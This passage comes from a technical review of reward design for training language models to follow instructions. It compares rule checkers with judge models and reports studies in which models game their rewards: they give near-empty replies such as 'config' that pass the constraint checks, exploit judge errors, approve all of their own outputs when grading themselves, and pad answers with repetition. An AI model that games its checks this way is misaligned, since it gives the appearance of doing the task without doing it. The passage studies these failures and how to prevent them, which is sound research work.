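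The constant share does count against another part of their account, in which unsound reasoning reaches the right answer less often as training goes on. In this example, if sound reasoning always succeeds, the success rate of unsound reasoning rises from 7% (6 out of 86) to 31% (18 out of 58). Training seems to have made the model better at sound reasoning and also better at reaching the right answer through unsound reasoning.

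When Ding and colleagues gave solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher scores on a maths competition. They suggest that lucky or incomplete solutions help a model that can't yet produce sound ones but distract it later.

The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks whose answers a program can score. They measured the reasoning in two ways. First, they cut it off at successive points and checked whether the model's final answer became less likely. If it didn't, the model had in effect settled on the answer before writing the reasoning. Second, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest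 to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. If GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer both times, the reasoning was probably complete enough to follow on its own.

Training on answers alone lowered the first measure on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17, sometimes while accuracy rose. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning was probably never needed.

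This loss matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to check the model's work. Yu and colleagues avoided it by adding rewards for the two measures, which improved the reasoning without changing accuracy.

### The kind of error and its rate

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about how dangerous wrongly accepted responses are. Some think training is robust to such errors and any reward hacking comes from habits the model already had, while others think training amplifies the hacking.

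After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict disappears once the studies are sorted by the kind of error, and that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on a maths benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Errors that a model can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse, even when they are rare at the start. Systematic errors that a model can't trigger, such as those of some incomplete software tests, tend to do limited damage.

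The arithmetic experiment strongly supports this, since randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered the score by 3.4 points, while accepting one word lowered it by 85. But the rule has exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped at random, and in the first set of access-control runs, random misreading did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

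## Experiments comparing narrow rule checks with broader model judges

When a rule check leaves out too much of the task, a language model can judge the rest. But judges make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit those mistakes. An accurate check of part of the task might therefore train a better model than an unreliable check of the whole task. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the main experimental evidence for this view. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the same training data and found nearly the opposite.

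### Training on hard constraints, soft constraints or both

The training data, called VerInstruct, contains about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Programs check the hard constraints, such as length and keywords, and a judge model, Qwen3-32B, checks the soft ones, such as style. Zeng and colleagues used GRPO to train models on the hard-constraint part of the data, the soft-constraint part, or all of it. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise.

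They tested the models on five benchmarks. IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in eight languages, contain only hard constraints. FollowBench and CFBench, a set of 1,000 prompts modelled on real use, also contain soft ones. A response counts as a success only if it meets all its constraints. These are the averages over the five benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Both |
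|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Hard-only training scored 0.8 to 2.7 points higher than soft-only training on all four models. For the three Qwen models, it also scored higher on CFBench and FollowBench, where soft-only training should have had an advantage. For Llama, it tied on one of these benchmarks and scored half a point lower on the other. Hard-only training got these results with less than a quarter of the data, so learning to follow mechanical rules seems to help with other kinds of constraint.

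The comparison with the mixture is much closer. Hard-only training leads by 0.1 points averaged over the four models, but the mixture came out slightly ahead for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama. The paper's main text describes the two as on par, which is a fairer reading than the abstract's claim that hard-only models "consistently outperform those trained on mixed datasets". On CFBench, the mixture tied with hard-only training twice and beat it twice, by 2 and 3 points.

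Differences this small could easily be noise. For example, the 7B model's two-point lead on IFBench after hard-only training amounts to about six prompts. The results suggest that adding judged constraints helped very little here, not that it did harm. Training did take much longer with the mixture, at 19.6 minutes per step for the 32B model compared with 6.5 minutes with rules alone.

### What judges miss

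Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the judge. They had three experts label responses to 200 examples, half from IFEval and half from CFBench, and compared the labels with the verdicts of several checkers. *Precision* is the share of accepted responses that meet the constraints. The other number is the share of incorrect responses that the checker rejects.

| Checker | Hard: precision | Soft: precision | Hard: bad responses caught | Soft: bad responses caught |
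|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule program | 96.0% | – | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0% | 86.3% | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.7% | 78.2% | 44.1% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 74.5% | 30.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, one constraint at a time | 82.6% | 83.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

The effect of the low catch rates is easy to underestimate from the precision figures. Suppose 30 of 100 responses break a constraint. A judge that catches 20.9% of them rejects about 6 and rewards the other 24. If it also accepts all 70 good responses, its precision is 70/94, or about 74%, which is only slightly better than the 70% a judge would get by accepting everything.

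Part of the problem is that, during training, the judge had to assess all of an instruction's soft constraints at once. When it assessed them one at a time, it caught more than twice as many bad responses. Similarly, *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes a reward model that scores each constraint separately and gives better training results than QwQ-32B scoring them all together.

Judges also do worse when they have to find the relevant passage in a long text. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked judges about one criterion at a time and compared 305 verdicts with human labels, 78 of which were rejections. Google's Gemma-4-31B caught only 10 of the 78 failures when it was given the full prompt and the whole document. When it was given only the passage in question, it caught 33 and wrongly rejected 6 of the 227 good passages.

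Some judges reject many responses that pass the rule checks. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B for a single verdict on each response. It rejected 66% of the responses that failed the rule checks, but accepted only 48% of those that passed. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable. For example, a judge might reject a list of science fiction books because it considers one of them political fiction, a problem that a program that counts list items can't detect.

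### Does accuracy explain the results?

To test their explanation, Zeng and colleagues added errors to the rule checker. With probability *p*, a response received the full reward whether or not it met the constraints. Error rates up to 10% did no harm, and higher rates generally lowered the model's scores. They also estimated the value of *p* that would match how often the judge missed bad responses. At equivalent error rates, the hard-only, soft-only and mixed models scored almost the same on IFEval.

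This test shows that wrongly accepting responses at random can reduce a rule-trained model's gains, but not that a judge's errors have the same effect. A compliant response always passes in this test and a non-compliant one passes with probability *p*, so compliant responses still earn more reward on average. A real judge may consistently prefer some kind of bad response, and a model can learn to produce it. The arithmetic experiments showed that such errors can do far more damage than random ones, so this test may understate the harm from a bad judge.

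The CFBench results are harder to interpret because the paper describes the hard-only model as clearly ahead there but concludes that hard-only training with a noisy reward doesn't generalize.

The evidence that variety matters little is even weaker. Zeng and colleagues varied how many constraints each training instruction contained and found that most of the benefit came from the first quarter or so. But going from two constraints on length and keywords to six doesn't add the kind of variety that would help a model learn about tone.

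Dash and colleagues ran a cleaner test of accuracy by using only training prompts with IFEval-style constraints, which kept the variety fixed while the source of the reward changed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere for 200 steps on each reward. The judge received the true constraints in some runs and a checklist that DeepSeek-R1 had written from the prompt in others.

| Source of the reward | IFEval score |
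|---|---|
| No training | 73.89 |
| The starting model as judge, generated checklist | 73.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, generated checklist | 82.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, generated checklist | 84.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, true constraints | 86.58 |
| Rule program | 87.20 |

Training with the weakest judge did not improve the model, while training with the strongest came within 0.6 points of training with the rule program. This supports the idea that accuracy matters, but it also means a good enough judge can nearly match a program even on constraints that programs are well suited to check. The test covers only one small model and no soft constraints, so it doesn't show how well a judge works for training tone or style.

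A judge can also get worse during training. In another run, Dash and colleagues had the model grade its own responses as it trained, so its grading changed along with its weights. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 over 400 steps, apparently because it learned to approve nearly everything.

### Evidence from attention

Zeng and colleagues also tried to explain why training on narrow rules would help with softer constraints. They examined attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. Soft-only training shifted weight from the request to the constraints, while hard-only training shifted it the other way. They conclude that the hard-only model had internalized a general skill of following instructions and so relied less on attention to the constraints.

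Attention weights are weak evidence for that conclusion. If the hard-only model had put more weight on the constraints, one could just as easily have called it more careful. Showing that the shift caused the better scores would require changing the attention and measuring the effect on the scores. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is only a qualitative proxy. More weight on the request also doesn't mean that the model answers it better, which they could have checked by having someone rate the answers.

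### A recipe with at most one soft constraint

Based on these findings, Zeng and colleagues propose a two-step recipe. First, they train briefly on all the data and discard any prompt on which the model never earned a reward. Second, they limit each remaining prompt to one soft constraint, because the judge is more reliable when it checks only one.

The recipe raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to 64.79, compared with 57.26 for the ordinary mixture, and Qwen2.5-32B's to 70.55, compared with 65.03. These are the paper's best results for models the researchers trained, and they come from a reward that still includes a judge.

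Most of the improvement came from the first step, filtering, which alone raised the 7B model's score from 51.56 to 62.73. Limiting soft constraints added another 2.1 points. The researchers describe the filter as a way to make the reward more precise, but the gain may have a simpler explanation. Prompts where every response gets 0 provide no training signal in GRPO, so removing them leaves more useful prompts in each batch, even if the judge is no more accurate than before. Filtering the hard-only data in the same way would show whether the remaining soft constraints help, but the published ablation doesn't include that run.

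The recipe didn't noticeably damage other abilities. The 7B model's score on a writing benchmark went from 5.9 to 6.0, and its GSM8K maths score stayed at about 92. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with a loss of 76.8 points for the Qwen model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on constraints alone. The comparison is misleading because Pyatkin and colleagues started from a base model rather than the finished assistant.

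### Removing the judge or the program

Peng and colleagues trained an early version of Tülu 3 8B, from after its supervised training but before DPO. Their full reward averages two scores, each 0 or 1: a program checks whether the response meets all the hard constraints, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checks whether it meets all the soft ones. They then removed or replaced parts of the reward:

| Who checks hard constraints | Who checks soft constraints | IFEval | CFBench |
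|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge | Judge | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Nobody | Judge | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Program | Nobody | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| (before training) | | 68.4 | 63.0 |

Removing the code check cut the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.2 and left CFBench about the same. Removing the judge cut CFBench from 72.0 to 59.0, below the model's score before training, and cut IFEval to 74.7. Training only on judged soft constraints therefore gave a slightly better IFEval score than training only on rules, even though IFEval contains only rules. Zeng and colleagues found the reverse on all four of their models.

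As the second row shows, letting the judge check everything lowered scores by less than 3 points on either benchmark, so the judge was a fairly good substitute for the program. The program was still better, and in a separate test of pairs of responses the judge did particularly badly on length and keywords, which require counting. Using each checker for what it does best is now an established approach. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training assistants, uses Python functions to check conditions such as paragraph counts and forbidden words, and a judge to check the rest.

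### Training in separate stages

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses different training methods for soft and hard constraints. The first stage covers soft constraints and works much like DPO. For each instruction, the model learns to prefer one response over three worse ones. To get the worse responses, the researchers had a language model answer altered versions of the instruction, with half of the soft constraints removed, all removed, or all reversed. The second stage is ordinary RLVR with programs that check the hard constraints.

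The model can't discover new ways to fool a judge as it trains, because the responses in the first stage are fixed in advance and the second stage uses only programs.

Hong and colleagues tested each stage separately on two models. The CFBench scores here are the share of responses that meet every constraint.

| Starting model | Training | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 69.4 | 24.4 | 44 |
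| | Hard stage only | 80.2 | 37.8 | 45 |
| | Soft stage only | 79.4 | 38.4 | 46 |
| | Both stages | 87.0 | 44.2 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before DPO | None | 68.3 | 22.1 | 29 |
| | Hard stage only | 85.1 | 42.2 | 33 |
| | Soft stage only | 80.1 | 35.0 | 33 |
| | Both stages | 90.4 | 50.3 | 35 |

Using both stages together beat using either one alone in every comparison. The results come from single runs, so the one- or two-point differences on CFBench are weak evidence, but the gains on IFEval and IFBench are large.

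Separating the constraints explains only part of this. When the researchers applied both methods in turn to all the constraints, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.5 on IFEval and 41.1 on IFBench, about 3 points below the version that separated soft and hard constraints. The comparison covers only the two benchmarks with hard constraints, so it doesn't show whether separation helps with soft ones.

### Why the studies disagree

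Zeng's and Peng's teams used the same data, but their experiments differed in several other ways:

| | Peng and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Tülu 3 8B before DPO | Four finished assistants |
| Judge | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| Reward | Average of program's and judge's scores | 1 only if every constraint passes |
| Training length | Best checkpoint, usually within 200 steps of 32 prompts | 600 steps of 128 prompts |

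The two papers' CFBench scores also seem to be on different scales. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 74.0 in one paper and 44.0 in the other. Hong and colleagues report that the model trained with the full VerIF reward met 72.0% of individual constraints, and that 33.0% of its responses met all of them. The drop from 72.0% to 59.0% therefore can't be compared directly with Zeng's results, but a difference in scale doesn't explain why training without the judge left the model below its starting score.

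The starting model probably doesn't explain it either. Hong and colleagues trained the same version of Tülu 3 on hard constraints alone, and its CFBench score rose from 29 to 33.

A more likely explanation is how much of each prompt the program covered. About 77.7% of the constraints in VerInstruct are soft, so without the judge, Peng's reward covered an average of only 1.4 of the 6.2 constraints on a prompt. Hong's data has about 4 hard constraints out of 7.8. Zeng's team describes the 77.7% as a share of examples rather than of constraints, which suggests that their hard-only prompts had few or no unscored constraints. If so, Peng's "hard-only" reward was much more partial than Zeng's. A model rewarded for only one of five constraints may well learn to ignore the other four. Neither team tested this by varying the share of scored constraints while keeping the prompts the same.

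The way the two teams combined scores may also matter, though this explanation is also untested. Under Zeng's all-or-nothing rule, a judge that accepts nearly everything has little influence on prompts with both kinds of constraint, because the program's check determines the reward in almost every case. That would help explain why the mixture did about as well as hard constraints alone. In Peng's average, the judge's verdict always counts for half the reward.

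Peng and colleagues tested the effect of the judge's strength by replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 76.9, although a program was still checking the hard constraints. This agrees with Zeng's claim that an inaccurate judge harms results. But the weaker judge still gave better results than no judge (76.9 against 74.7 on IFEval and 71.0 against 59.0 on CFBench), so a difference in judges can't be the whole explanation.

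The evidence on the number of constraints is only partial. Adding a second constraint made Zeng's judge less accurate, and limiting prompts to one soft constraint slightly improved the trained model. A longer training run gives a model more time to exploit either kind of reward, but neither team compared the rewards at several training lengths.

Both teams used VerInstruct, so the source of the constraints can't explain this disagreement. It may explain why hard-only training looked better in Zeng's experiments than in those that produced "config". Peng and colleagues built VerInstruct from existing responses. They had a language model list constraints that each response already met, and they based length limits on the response's actual length. A good answer that meets the constraints therefore exists, and a one-word reply will often fail. IFBench instead appends constraints to a request,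 as Yoon and colleagues note, and many of these constraints are easier to meet with a nearly empty answer. A direct test of this explanation would attach both kinds of constraint to the same requests.

### What constraint benchmarks leave out

Zeng's five benchmarks all measure whether responses meet constraints. Some soft constraints concern content, so an empty answer wouldn't always pass, but a high score still doesn't mean that the answer is good. Goldstein and colleagues compared two rewards and also looked at what happened to the responses. One was the rule-only reward from IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench. The other, LIFT-Train, asks the model to draft a document, and most of its reward comes from a judge that checks whether each section contains the required content. These are the changes in Qwen2.5-7B's scores after 180 steps:

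| Benchmark | Rules only | Mostly judged content |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench (same kind of task as LIFT-Train) | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each reward mostly raised scores on the benchmark that resembles it. On the two benchmarks that resemble neither reward, the judged reward led to higher scores, but by less than 3 points.

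The responses themselves differed far more. With rules only, the median length on held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8, and some consisted of empty section headings or one phrase repeated many times. With LIFT-Train, no response that short scored that high.

Some of this contrast comes from the task, because drafting a document calls for a longer response. But Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version without outlines. Its prompts looked more like IFTrain's, its reward still covered content, and the responses didn't collapse either.

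The judge in these runs, Gemma-4-31B, had caught only 33 of the 78 failures in the comparison with human labels, but it was accurate enough to prevent empty answers. Detecting that a section on the history of the ice hockey championships contains no history is much easier than deciding whether it covers that history adequately. A judge too unreliable to teach fine points of style may therefore still stop a model from abandoning the request.

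## Tests of adding a reward for answer quality

A constraint check ignores the request, so an obvious remedy is to add a signal that takes the request into account. Researchers have tried three in instruction following: the score of a preference model, a yes-or-no verdict from a language model, and the probability that the frozen reference policy gives to a response. Each kept answers from getting much worse but also reduced the gain in constraint satisfaction. How much this loss matters is debatable, because part of the gain came from replies like "config".

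### A bonus from a preference model

Pyatkin and colleagues proposed a remedy in the same paper that introduced IF-RLVR. They took the reward model released with Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that gives higher scores to responses it expects people to prefer, and let it adjust the constraint reward. If *V* is the constraint reward and *S* is the preference score, the final reward *F* is

```
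F = V + 1        if V > 0 and S > 7
F = V − 0.5      if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
F = V            if V ≤ 0
```

The threshold of 7 is about the reward model's average score over a large set of responses. A response that meets no constraint gets no bonus, so the model being trained can't earn reward by writing well and ignoring the constraints. The formula also uses the score only to sort responses into two groups. This is a sensible precaution, since *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) warns that adding a reward model's raw scores to a rule-based reward can destabilize training.

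In the theory section's group of eight responses, one was substantive and met the constraint, three were nearly empty and met it, and four were substantive and broke it. If the preference model scores all the substantive responses above 7 and all the nearly empty ones below, the formula gives rewards of 2 for the substantive response that met the constraint, 0.5 for each nearly empty one and 0 for the four that broke the constraint. The mean reward is 0.4375 and the standard deviation is about 0.63, so the advantages are about +2.46, +0.10 and −0.69, respectively.

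The empty replies had an advantage of +1 under the constraint reward alone, so they have lost most of it. But they still do slightly better than the substantive answers, whose average advantage is −0.06. An empty reply that passes earns 0.5, while a good answer that fails earns nothing.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the bonus on the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
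|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and preference bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The bonus prevented about five sixths of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the model trained with it kept a little under half of the gain on IFEval and only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe this model as slightly worse at following instructions than the one trained on constraints alone. That understates the gap, which was 14.6 points on IFBench.

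The two runs may not have been equally long. The run with the bonus used 1,100 steps and eight responses per prompt, while the paper's general set-up uses about 2,000 steps and 16 responses. If the constraint-only run followed the general set-up, less training could partly explain why the run with the bonus gained less on constraints and scored better on AlpacaEval. Separately, AlpacaEval doesn't cover answers to requests with constraints.

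The formula has a weakness on difficult prompts. Suppose the constraint is so awkward that even the best compliant answer reads oddly and scores 6. All four passing responses then earn 0.5 and the four failing ones earn 0. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as without the penalty. So when a prompt has a single constraint, the penalty of 0.5 has no effect unless some other response in the group has earned the bonus.

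The quality reward also has less influence when a prompt has many constraints. If each constraint is worth 1 point, an empty reply that meets all five earns 4.5 points, while a good answer that meets three earns 4.

### A judge with a veto

Guo's team used a stricter rule. Their check on the user's intent, called IntentCheck, has a veto:

```
reward = 1   if every constraint passes and the judge finds the request fulfilled
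reward = 0   otherwise
```

The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, checks whether the response includes everything the user asked for, is coherent, suits the type of request, and is safe. A response that fails any of these checks fails overall. The name of a slot in the judge's prompt suggests that the judge receives the instruction without the constraints that programs check. That would be a good choice, because a judge given those constraints might credit an empty reply for obeying them.

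In the eight-response example, only the good compliant answer earns a reward, so it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Substantive answers now average +0.23, so training favours them.

Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate (the share of trap instructions on which the model takes a known shortcut) from 14.53% to 7.60%. They don't say which model or run had the 14.53% rate. It is far below the 65.7% peak of the run that used only programs, so it may come from the untrained model or from another point in a run without the check.

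IntentCheck had a clearer effect on constraint scores, which it lowered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.6% on IFEval before training, 90.0% after training without IntentCheck, and 83.7% after training with it. The gain with IntentCheck was nearly two thirds of the gain without it.

There is less evidence about the quality of the answers. The model's average over 12 general benchmarks barely changed (66.95 before training and 67.18 after), but these benchmarks mostly test reasoning, knowledge, maths and code. Its score on WildBench, which uses real users' requests, rose from 18.3 to 30.7. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both supplied the reward and graded that test, so the model may have learned to produce answers that this particular grader scores highly.

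Results on FollowBench, graded by GPT-4o, were mixed. The 7B model's overall score rose from 52.0 to 56.1, but its score on content constraints fell from 57.6 to 48.8. The percentages are consistent with 25 prompts at each of five levels, in which case the fall amounts to 11 responses and could be partly chance. The 32B model improved slightly on content constraints. Still, it is a little worrying that the 7B model got worse on content after training with a check on the user's intent.

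IntentCheck also needs a lot of compute. Training the 7B model took about 35 hours on eight GPUs, with eight more running the judge, which also checked the soft constraints. A 7B judge reduced hacking almost as much as the 32B one, but the model trained with it scored 81.9% on IFEval and lost 2.3 points on the general average. A weak judge may therefore be enough to stop the crudest shortcuts but not to protect the model's other abilities.

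A reward based on a yes-or-no verdict also does not train the model to improve answers that already pass, because a barely adequate explanation gets the same reward as an excellent one.

### Likelihood between two bounds

Yoon and colleagues wanted to protect quality without a judge or a reward model. Their Bayes decomposition had shown that the constraint reward leaves out how likely a response is given the request alone. The frozen reference policy can estimate this likelihood, and it is usually already in memory for the KL penalty. Their method, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), rewards a response whose likelihood falls within a range set separately for each prompt.

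Before training, the reference policy generates two responses to every prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. It then scores both responses by their average log-probability per token, given the request alone. The constrained response's score becomes the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained response's score the upper bound, ℓ₁.

During training, the reward depends on where a new response's score, ℓ, falls:

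| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | The constraint reward, with no bonus |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | The constraint reward plus α, if the response meets at least one constraint |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

The main experiments set α to 0.1. A response below the lower bound fits the request less well than what the model wrote before training, so it may answer the request poorly. A response above the upper bound is more predictable than the model's natural answer to the plain request, so it may be padded or repetitive. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, there is no bonus, and the model earns the constraint reward up to ℓ₁ and nothing above it.

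For the request to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B's answer had an average log-probability of −1.25, and the two-sentence reply from constraint-only training had −5.05. Suppose the bonus for this prompt went to answers between −1.25 and −0.70 (the upper bound is invented). The CALIF-trained model's actual answer, at −0.84, would get the bonus, but the two-sentence reply would not. A text that repeated one phrase over and over might score −0.30, which is above the range, and would also get no bonus.

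These are the averages over the five models that Yoon and colleagues trained:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraints alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction, with no loss of quality on average. Among responses that passed both before and after training, quality changed by +0.01, compared with −1.26 after training on constraints alone.

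Yoon and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol compare the two trained versions' answers directly. The model judged each pair in both orders, and a version won only if its answer was preferred both times. With ties counted as half a win, CALIF won 78.1% of the comparisons, ranging from 71.8% to 83.3% across the five trained models. The quality result is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the 1-to-10 scale, but it could still reflect the preferences of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also gave the ratings.

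The rubric benchmarks provide a broader test. CALIF beat the untrained model in 40 of 45 comparisons, whereas constraint-only training had done so in 14. But three of the five exceptions were on ComplexBench's utility score:

| Starting model | Change in utility, constraints alone | Change in utility, CALIF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −10.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | −4.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | −7.7 | −0.9 |
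| Qwen3-4B, thinking | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | −8.9 | −0.3 |

CALIF therefore made the models better at following requirements but left their answers about as useful as before. This is what its design would suggest, since both bounds come from the untrained model's own answers and the reward includes no incentive to improve on them.

CALIF adds little compute to training. It requires two reference responses for each of the 95,373 training prompts, about 191,000 in total, compared with roughly three million responses in a full training run. After that, it needs at most one extra pass through the frozen model per response. That pass only computes the probability of a finished text, which is much faster than generating the text.

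### Removing the bounds

A simpler design would reward likelihood directly, with no bounds. Yoon and colleagues tried this with a bonus of α times the typical probability of a token, and they also tried removing one bound at a time. All the runs started from Qwen3-1.7B without thinking mode:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Log-probability per token | Tokens per response |
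|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints alone | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The direct bonus replaced one form of reward hacking with another. The model learned to repeat itself, which makes text easy to predict because a phrase that has already appeared several times is very likely to appear again. After training, only 17.7% of the token pairs in its responses were distinct, compared with 71.3% before.

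Without the lower bound, the result was much the same as with no bonus. This makes sense because nearly every short evasive reply is improbable enough to fall below the upper bound, so these replies receive the bonus along with the proper answers and the bonus can't steer the model. Removing the upper bound did less damage, but responses grew longer and quality fell by about half a point.

The upper bound has a drawback too. A mild constraint, such as a ban on the word "aesculapius", may not affect the answer at all. The model's normal answers then already comply, and their likelihoods follow the same distribution as that of the single unconstrained answer that set the bound. About half will exceed the bound by chance and earn nothing, however good they are.

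Yoon and colleagues tested how much the randomness of the bounds matters by sampling eight responses of each kind and using confidence intervals around the average likelihoods. A slightly wider range scored 30.7 on constraints and 4.00 on quality, and a slightly narrower one scored 28.7 and 4.04. The wider range may have helped a little by rejecting fewer good answers, but the two-point difference could easily be noise. Either way, the method doesn't need exact bounds.

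### How a bonus of 0.1 can matter

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, the effect of a bonus depends on its size relative to the other reward differences in that group. A bonus of 0.1 can therefore matter even alongside a constraint reward of up to 1. The following arithmetic is an illustration, not a finding of Yoon and colleagues.

Suppose all eight responses meet every constraint and only one falls between the bounds. The rewards are seven 1s and one 1.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.033. The response with the bonus gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the others get about −0.38. The advantages would be the same if one response passed a constraint check and seven failed.

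The size of the bonus cancels out completely in such a group. For pass/fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G when *k* of *G* responses pass. If all the responses are otherwise tied and *k* of them earn a bonus of α, the standard deviation is α times that. Dividing by it leaves

```
with the bonus:         √( (G − k) / k )
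without the bonus:    − √( k / (G − k) )
```

and α has disappeared. This fits what happened when Yoon and colleagues varied α from 0.001 to 1.0: every value preserved quality, although larger values reduced the gain in constraint satisfaction. The direct likelihood bonus also fits. It was worth about 0.02 for a response with the untrained model's typical likelihood and about 0.05 for one with the final model's, and that difference of 0.03 was apparently enough to produce pages of repetition.

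Even a small extra reward can harm performance on the main task. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, this reward was often the main difference between attempts. At each coefficient Wang tried (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), the model learned to predict almost perfectly but succeeded at no more than 1% of the tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of a model trained without the extra reward.

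The division magnifies noise in the same way. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that when a reward model gives several responses nearly equal scores, dividing turns meaningless differences between them into large advantages. Removing the division raised a Llama model's AlpacaEval score from 48.7 to 52.6.

Without the division, however, CALIF's bonus would be much weaker, with advantages of only +0.0875 and −0.0125 in the tied group. OLMo 3's developers dropped the division, so anyone adding CALIF to a recipe like theirs might need a larger α. A tool-use experiment gives some evidence of this risk. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format, but without the division, none did.

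The magnification happens only when responses are tied or nearly tied on constraints. In the original eight-response group, where half the responses fail, a bonus of 0.1 raises the good compliant answer's advantage to only +1.14, while the empty replies still get +0.95. CALIF's training prompts have at most five constraints, so each constraint is worth at least 0.2. With α at 0.1, the bonus can never make up for a missed constraint, so it works as a tie-breaker.

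This makes it a little puzzling that CALIF protects quality on hard constraints, where ties should be rare at first. The model may learn from easier prompts to always answer the request. Or ties may become common once the model can meet most constraints, and the bonus may then keep empty replies from becoming dominant. Counting the tied groups throughout training would help distinguish these explanations.

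### Likelihood compared with a judge

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood test with a judge and kept the bonus at 0.1. A response that met at least one constraint got the bonus if the judge rated it above that judge's average rating for the training data. They tried both the untrained copy of the model and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as judges.

| Starting model | Source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Utility |
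|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 | 58.6 |
| | Untrained copy as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 | 57.7 |
| | Larger judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 | 63.2 |
| | Untrained copy as judge | 39.3 | 5.23 | 61.9 |
| | Larger judge | 41.0 | 5.32 | 62.9 |

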